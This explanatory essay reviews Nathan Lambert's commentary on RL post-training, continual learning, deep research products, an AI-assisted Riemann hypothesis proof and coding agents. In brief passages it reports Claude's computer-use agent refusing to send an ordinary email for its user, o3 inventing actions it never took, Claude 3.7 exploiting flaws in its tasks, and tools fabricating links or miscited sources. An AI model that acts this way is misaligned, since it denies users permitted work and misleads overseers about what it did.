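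According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot also treated RL, inference-time reasoning and long agent runs as one axis of scaling, and larger models and more data as the other. Within hours of its launch in July 2026, K3 topped WebDev Arena, a blind comparison of models' web programming. The commentary calls it the first open model to beat every closed one on a blind coding benchmark. Moonshot had also made the model larger, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL.

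Mixing maths, coding and agent tasks in one RL run brought a different difficulty, because improvements in one area eventually worsen performance in another. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, from mid-2026, Lambert said that "RL got expensive and conflict-prone".

Several labs now train a specialist model for each area and combine them through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, attempts a task, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist at every token. For one attempt, the quantity to reduce is

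$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

KL measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ, given the text so far. The student therefore gets feedback throughout a long episode, while outcome-based RL might give it one reward at the end. Each specialist still has to learn its subject first, usually through RL.

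NVIDIA used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and this was the extra stage that raised its Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by nearly ten points. NVIDIA also measured how much of each teacher's advantage the student recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{final score} - \text{score before distillation}}{\text{teacher's score} - \text{score before distillation}}$$

For example, if a student went from 40% to 55% and its teacher scored 60%, the recovery would be 75%. In the podcast, Timbers said that a significant gap to the teacher usually remained. NVIDIA had also found that it couldn't simply merge teachers with very different training histories.

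These results support Lambert's expectation that RL would keep improving models, and they suggest that his doubts about long episodes were too strong for software tasks. They give little reason to expect the same progress on tasks where each attempt needs a real laboratory or robot.

### Does a model need to learn on the job?

Another objection is that training for each skill in advance is the wrong goal. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that large companies were holding back from language models because it was hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of them, not because the companies were stodgy. He thought this was partly because the models can't learn continually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with Patel about the problem, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded more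 hopeful in August 2025.

Lambert replied in August in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He said continual learning as Patel described it didn't matter for the path AI was already on. He thought researchers would solve it eventually, but expected this to produce a new type of AI, separate from the steady improvement of systems built on language models. He also thought existing models already counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Patel reserved for systems able to automate nearly all knowledge work.

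Lambert wasn't sure he wanted continual learning either. In his June Interconnects post, he compared it to TikTok's feed, which can identify a person's interests within minutes. He feared what a company could do with a much stronger optimizer that learned from private conversations, and was more comfortable with models that learn on a user's own device. A chatbot that remembers past corrections could provide much of the benefit without changing its weights.

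Patel (2025) took the argument further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointing to the companies building RL environments to teach models to use browsers or make financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he argued, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. He described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model for that. But each laboratory prepares slides differently, and building a new training programme for every such task would cost more than it saved.

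The argument has a gap, because preparation can save effort even for a good learner. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, where one round of training serves every user. His objection is stronger for knowledge specific to one workplace. But a model may not need continual learning to acquire that knowledge if it can pick up enough from instructions, examples and notes in its context. One reader suggested in a reply to the essay that training in enough varied environments might produce agents that learn new jobs this way, with their weights unchanged.

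Patel also complained that RLVR had no well-fitted public trend to justify optimistic forecasts. Khatri and colleagues had published their curves seven weeks earlier, but they predict scores on problems similar to those used in training, so the curves do little to address his point about unfamiliar work.

Lambert's remarks in October 2026 lend some support to Patel's description of the labs. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, he wrote that many training gains were coming from RL environments close to the evaluations. The latest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, had ranked near the top of a widely used index made up largely of short tasks, but when the index changed that month, eight closed models placed above it. Days earlier, Lambert and his co-host, Florian Brand, had discussed the model's uneven results on their podcast. Brand suspected that Moonshot's RL still favoured tasks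 with a clear goal over those where an agent must explore before it knows what to do. Closed models did better on exploratory tasks, so the weakness may come more from Moonshot's choice of environments than from RL itself.

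## How did he judge deep research products and the first agents?

Lambert reviews agents by trying them on his own work, such as looking up papers, repairing websites and making figures for his book. He uses no fixed set of tasks and no control condition, so his verdicts are one expert's impressions. They are better evidence of how a product felt to him in a given month than of how it ranked against others.

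### Claude's computer use

In the October 2024 Interconnects post *Claude's agentic future and the current state of the frontier models*, Lambert described trying a test version of a feature that let Anthropic's Claude operate a computer through its screen. The software takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, carries out the click or keystroke the model specifies, and repeats.

He first asked Claude to help him send an email to "Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher". Claude found his contact details, but after many turns it declined to write to anyone on a user's behalf because that might be impersonation or spam. He then asked it to find the first article he had published on Interconnects. Claude navigated slowly and ran into Anthropic's limit on requests. Each action also sent ten earlier screenshots, so a task of 100 actions would send nearly 1,000 images.

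Both attempts failed, but he called the agent "exactly the type of agent we've been expecting to see for years". He thought ChatGPT had been easier to pick up but that this agent had far more potential. He was judging the idea, since his two trials didn't show how much potential it had. The refusal also persuaded him that an agent doing his work would have to match his own tolerance for risk, which he expected to be easier with models running on his own machine.

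### Deep Research as a tool

He had far fewer reservations about OpenAI's Deep Research. In his February 2025 Interconnects post *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science*, he advised anyone in a knowledge-intensive job to use it. He had used it to research model evaluations, recent work on robot learning and scientific breakthroughs made with AI.

Lambert found three weaknesses in OpenAI's deep research product. Its searches tended to return pages written to rank well in search engines, its prose was long but contained little information, and it couldn't read or produce plots and diagrams. He expected OpenAI to fix all of these, and compared the product to a beta version of something better.

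His list omits the problem that worries many researchers most, whether the cited sources support the report. In *Is Deep Research deep?*, the economist John Quiggin (John Q, 2025) described using the product for a book on population. He would ask, for instance, whether theorists of the demographic transition had expected population to settle at a stable level. He then looked up every reference and compared the summary with the abstract or, for a book, with reviews. This saved him a lot of time compared with Google Scholar, but he thought the tool was "just doing summarisation".

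A commenter on the post, Alex SL, had a worse experience with a different tool, one built specifically for research. In one report, five of the nine references dealt with a tiny part of the topic. In another, the tool repeatedly cited sources for statements they didn't support and often could not have supported. This is a serious fault because readers have to open the source to discover it, whereas they can detect an invented reference with a search. Another commenter replied that John Q was doing the research himself, working from abstracts and reviews. John Q's experience does suggest that Lambert's advice is sound for people who check the references, but checking uses up some of the time saved.

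### From information to insight

In Interconnects, Lambert also took up the broader question of whether such tools could make discoveries. He started from Dwarkesh Patel's question to Anthropic's Dario Amodei about why models that have memorised nearly everything people have written haven't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Deep Research gave a model even more information, but no discovery had followed. Lambert thought people would have to either believe that further scaling would produce insight or accept that these were only very useful tools. He leaned towards the second view.

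He still thought the tools mattered, because much of science needs no great insight. Researchers also make progress by working on problems their field has already set or by finding a clear trend in many noisy results, and he thought Deep Research could probably do the latter. He expected AI to shorten the time needed for one PhD's worth of progress so much that journals might take longer to review a result than scientists took to produce it. He also expected that within a few years a scientist's impact would depend on having access to the best tools, knowing where AI falls short, and asking the right questions, the last of which he linked to insight.

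Lambert described the limit of these tools with a line from a pseudonymous Twitter account: "To an LLM, a novel discovery is indistinguishable from an error." A model trained to predict text will assign a low probability to a claim that contradicts what people have written, whether the claim is wrong or is right and new. Lambert added that letting models work in a laboratory would not solve this. He called the current wave of tools "computing engines, not insight engines" and concluded that they would never be fundamentally driven by insight.

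The weak step in Lambert's argument is the one about the laboratory. An experiment separates a new truth from an error even if the model can't tell them apart beforehand, and Lambert gave no reason why it wouldn't help. His argument works better if insight means knowing which experiment is worth running.

He also described a possible test that Ross Taylor had suggested on his podcast. It involves training a model only on documents written up to 1905, the year Einstein published four seminal papers, and seeing whether the model can be prompted to explain the photoelectric effect or arrive at special relativity. Taylor had never had enough computing power to try it.

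The result would be hard to interpret either way. Far less text survives from before 1905 than a modern model trains on, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little training data. A success might owe a lot to the prompt, since asking for a theory of the photoelectric effect already identifies the puzzle that matters. An Interconnects reader mentioned a smaller version of the test, published in *Nature* in 2019. The paper applied word2vec, a simple method that turns words into lists of numbers, to materials science literature up to a cut-off date, and predicted links between materials and properties that scientists discovered only later. Another reader objected to the premise, arguing that people can use a model to reach insights without the model having any of its own.

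### The insight claim after the Riemann proof

Mathematics provided a harder test in 2026 because nobody could have leaked the answers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a known estimate. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper.

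The organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed the proof a day later. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

A language model has helped make a major discovery. The line about errors turned out to matter less than it seemed, because Lean could check whether a proof was valid, however well Claude could judge its own ideas. The proof also looks a lot like the new connection that Patel had asked about. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

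It is harder to say how much of the insight was Alpöge's. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Alpöge's summary: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Anthropic reported in August that an earlier attempt by Claude had failed, though it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. It is unclear whether Alpöge's guidance made the difference, because nobody has run the two attempts with the same model and the same amount of computing.

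Other results needed much less help. In an article that Torres summarises, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Expert guidance therefore can't explain all of the year's new mathematics, even if the most famous result depended on it.

A separate dispute is whether solving a problem means understanding it. McBurnett reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, said after the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000, still far more than anyone will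 read. McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao's view that mathematicians should care less about being first to prove a result and more about digesting the proof, until the result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

AI is also helping to make the proof easier to understand. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the argument for the original hypothesis. The draft reduces the proof to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Rubinstein also checked a version of the Lean proof, posted on 25 November, that is only about 76,000 lines long. The proof may well become readable, and machines may do much of the work of making it so.

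Lambert's claim holds up best on choosing questions. In September, in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), the University of Toronto mathematician was impressed by several results, including an autonomous solution to the Erdős unit distance problem, but he thought models still struggled to build theories and find the right questions. Noam Brown of OpenAI had made a similar point in August about the company's Astra model, saying it "isn't building new branches of mathematics" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge).

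Lambert's February 2025 claim was wrong about where language models were heading if insight means reaching an important result that nobody had reached before, though it may have been right about Deep Research itself. If insight means seeing which questions are worth answering, the 2026 results are weak evidence against him, because people had posed the Riemann hypothesis and the Erdős problem long before.

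### o3 as a searcher

Lambert was next impressed by a more practical use of OpenAI's o3. While writing his April 2025 post on the model, he wanted an old animation of a motor boat that had learned to collect points in a racing game without finishing the race. Finding it by hand a few weeks earlier had taken him at least 15 minutes. He gave o3 a vague description, and it returned a direct link to the file. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in one of its two interfaces, made up a link.

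He was less happy with o3's consistency. In Interconnects he put its hit rate at 60 to 70%, against about 95% for o1 pro, a slower and more expensive OpenAI model, although he thought o3's best work was as good or a little better. These figures were impressions rather than measurements. A 65% hit rate is much less of a problem when failures are easy to spot. Anyone can open a link and see whether it shows a motor boat, and if each new attempt also had a 65% chance, two would find the file about 88% of the time. A wrong claim in a long report is harder to notice, so trying again doesn't help much.

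By June he rated o3's searching even more highly, although the model had invented actions it never took. It could look through tens of websites for an ordinary query, and he repeated a comparison to a "trained hunting dog on the scent". No other leading lab had released anything similar in the two months since o3 came out. He wrote that if this lasted through the summer, it would confirm that OpenAI had made a technical breakthrough in reliable tool use.

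### Claude Code and Anthropic's bet

In Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), Lambert gave a mixed review of Claude 4, which Anthropic had released that May. Of the few agents he had tried in the previous six months, he liked Claude Code best. But the new models were noticeably slower than Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored below Claude 3.7 on some popular coding benchmarks. He gave more weight to a test in which they exploited flaws in their tasks far less often than Claude 3.7, whose habits had annoyed many users. He also thought Anthropic's deep research product was weak, which counted against the idea that the company was ahead on agents in general.

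Lambert was most sceptical of the view that the lab with the best coding model would reach artificial general intelligence first by using it to speed up research. He argued that AI progress comes from many small insights and a great deal of work on data, and that computing resources and human attention limit it more than the ability to write software does. He thought coding was a good business for Anthropic but expected the company to end up much smaller than OpenAI or Google.

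A few weeks later he called Claude Code "a joy to use" and said its product-market fit was phenomenal. He admitted that he wasn't part of the core audience for coding agents, because he managed research and fixed problems across his organisation rather than building in one large codebase every day. His reviews from this period are therefore a better guide to how the agents perform on small projects than in professional software engineering.

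### Coding as the way to general agents

By September 2025 he had come much closer to Anthropic's view. In *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, he argued that coding was perhaps the last broad area where most people could still see frontier models improve. Chat had levelled off, few people gained directly from better theoretical mathematics, and he considered AI's ability to do novel science "too unproven" to be a target.

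Coding agents mattered to him because they could run commands, which let them search files, process data or manage a website as well as write code. He gave his agents everything he had written for Interconnects, about 400,000 tokens, and asked them for useful references while he drafted new posts. He called the project "very underbaked", but it turned up a quotation he used. He had also used agents to build a page comparing models for his textbook and to move his personal website off a commercial service.

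In that post, he put Claude Code and Codex well ahead of Cursor's agent, and Cursor's well ahead of GitHub Copilot, which felt "borderline drunk at the wheel". Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot could all run the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and he still found the gaps just as wide. If his impressions are right, the differences came from the harness. The shared model makes this comparison closer to an experiment than most of his reviews, but he didn't report running the same tasks in each product.

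Even the best agents often failed in complex codebases, and Lambert guessed that they would be able to build complex production software around 2027. One reader replied that his team was already doing so with Claude Code. Lambert also quoted with approval a different concern from Taylor, who sometimes felt wonderful after an effortless day with Claude Code but was fairly sure he had done less work.

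### The jump around New Year

Lambert's tone changed in January 2026, when he wrote in *Claude Code Hits Different* that Claude Code with the Opus 4.5 model had crossed a meaningful threshold. He compared the experience to trying ChatGPT for the first time. People with no programming background could now build websites, small apps and data analysis tools. Agents still did much better on new projects than in established codebases, where new features have to meet other engineers' standards.

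He couldn't fully explain the change. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, but the improvement seemed to arrive at least some weeks later. He suspected that a small change to the product had brought large gains, "real (or perceived)". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also noticed a jump at about that time. He wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Both men are enthusiasts who follow the same news, so their accounts aren't fully independent.

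Twelve days after that post, Lambert wrote in *Get Good at Agents* that he had undersold the effect on his own job. He now planned with GPT-5 Pro, had Claude Code do the work, and sent hard problems back to GPT-5 Pro with a detailed prompt. Claude had modernised one of his old research projects, built a verification bot for his Discord server and made many figures for his book. It was also close to finishing a substantial feature for his team's RL code, which it worked on while he was at dinner. The agents were slow and made mistakes, though they caught most of their mistakes themselves.

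He worried that his old habits would hold him back, because he gave agents tasks that were too small and supervised them too closely. "Agents push the humans up the org chart", he wrote, meaning that engineers would have to design systems and researchers to run something like a lab. He later told a reader on Interconnects that having to keep thinking about what his agents were doing was "a mental tax".

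### Claude, Codex and their rivals in 2026

For most of the year he compared Claude with Codex. In *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (February 2026), he preferred Claude Opus 4.6 because it was easier to use, though he thought OpenAI's new Codex model was slightly better at finding bugs. He could ask Claude to tidy a branch of code and submit it, and trust it to understand what he meant. Codex needed more detailed instructions and might skip files or put things in strange places. Both sometimes ignored an instruction when he queued several, and a bug in Claude Code's subagents could make the terminal unusable. He had barely looked at the benchmark scores. He also conceded that he had been sceptical of Anthropic's bet on code in May 2025, which he blamed on being distracted by announcements such as gold-medal scores in mathematics.

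GPT-5.4 changed his opinion of OpenAI's agents in March. He had given up on each earlier one after a series of small failures, often in git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. In Interconnects' *GPT 5.4 is a big step for Codex*, he called it the first OpenAI agent that could handle a wide range of odd jobs. He found that it followed instructions precisely, worked quickly and handled long sessions better, while Claude was better at guessing his intent. Both still dropped items when he gave them several at once. He listed more advantages for GPT-5.4 but still started his day with Claude because he enjoyed it more.

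Lambert was open about how informal his testing was. In April, he wrote in *Interconnects* that using a new Claude or GPT model in his own workflows for a few hours was a good "vibe test." He thought the same test made no sense for open models, which people often choose so they can adapt them to one particular use.

By late May, he found GPT-5.5 a bit smarter than Claude and was organizing much of his work around the Codex app, which he could run from his phone. He kept Claude for writing and broader tasks. He wrote in Interconnects that no open model had yet had a breakthrough like Opus 4.5's and that even Google had no real competitor to the two leading agents, though he had not yet tested Gemini 3.5 Flash properly.

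In October, Lambert (2026) said in *Interconnects* that he still liked Anthropic's Claude Fable for "very blurry things", such as looking over his slides, because it seemed to understand him a little better. He called Opus "really, really grindy" and thought open models suited that kind of persistent, well-defined work because they could be faster and cheaper. He also judged the best OpenAI and Anthropic models much more flexible and reliable than open ones. By his latest podcast, on 2 December, Google was back in contention, and the segment reviewing Gemini 4 Neon included the advice "TRY IT!!!"
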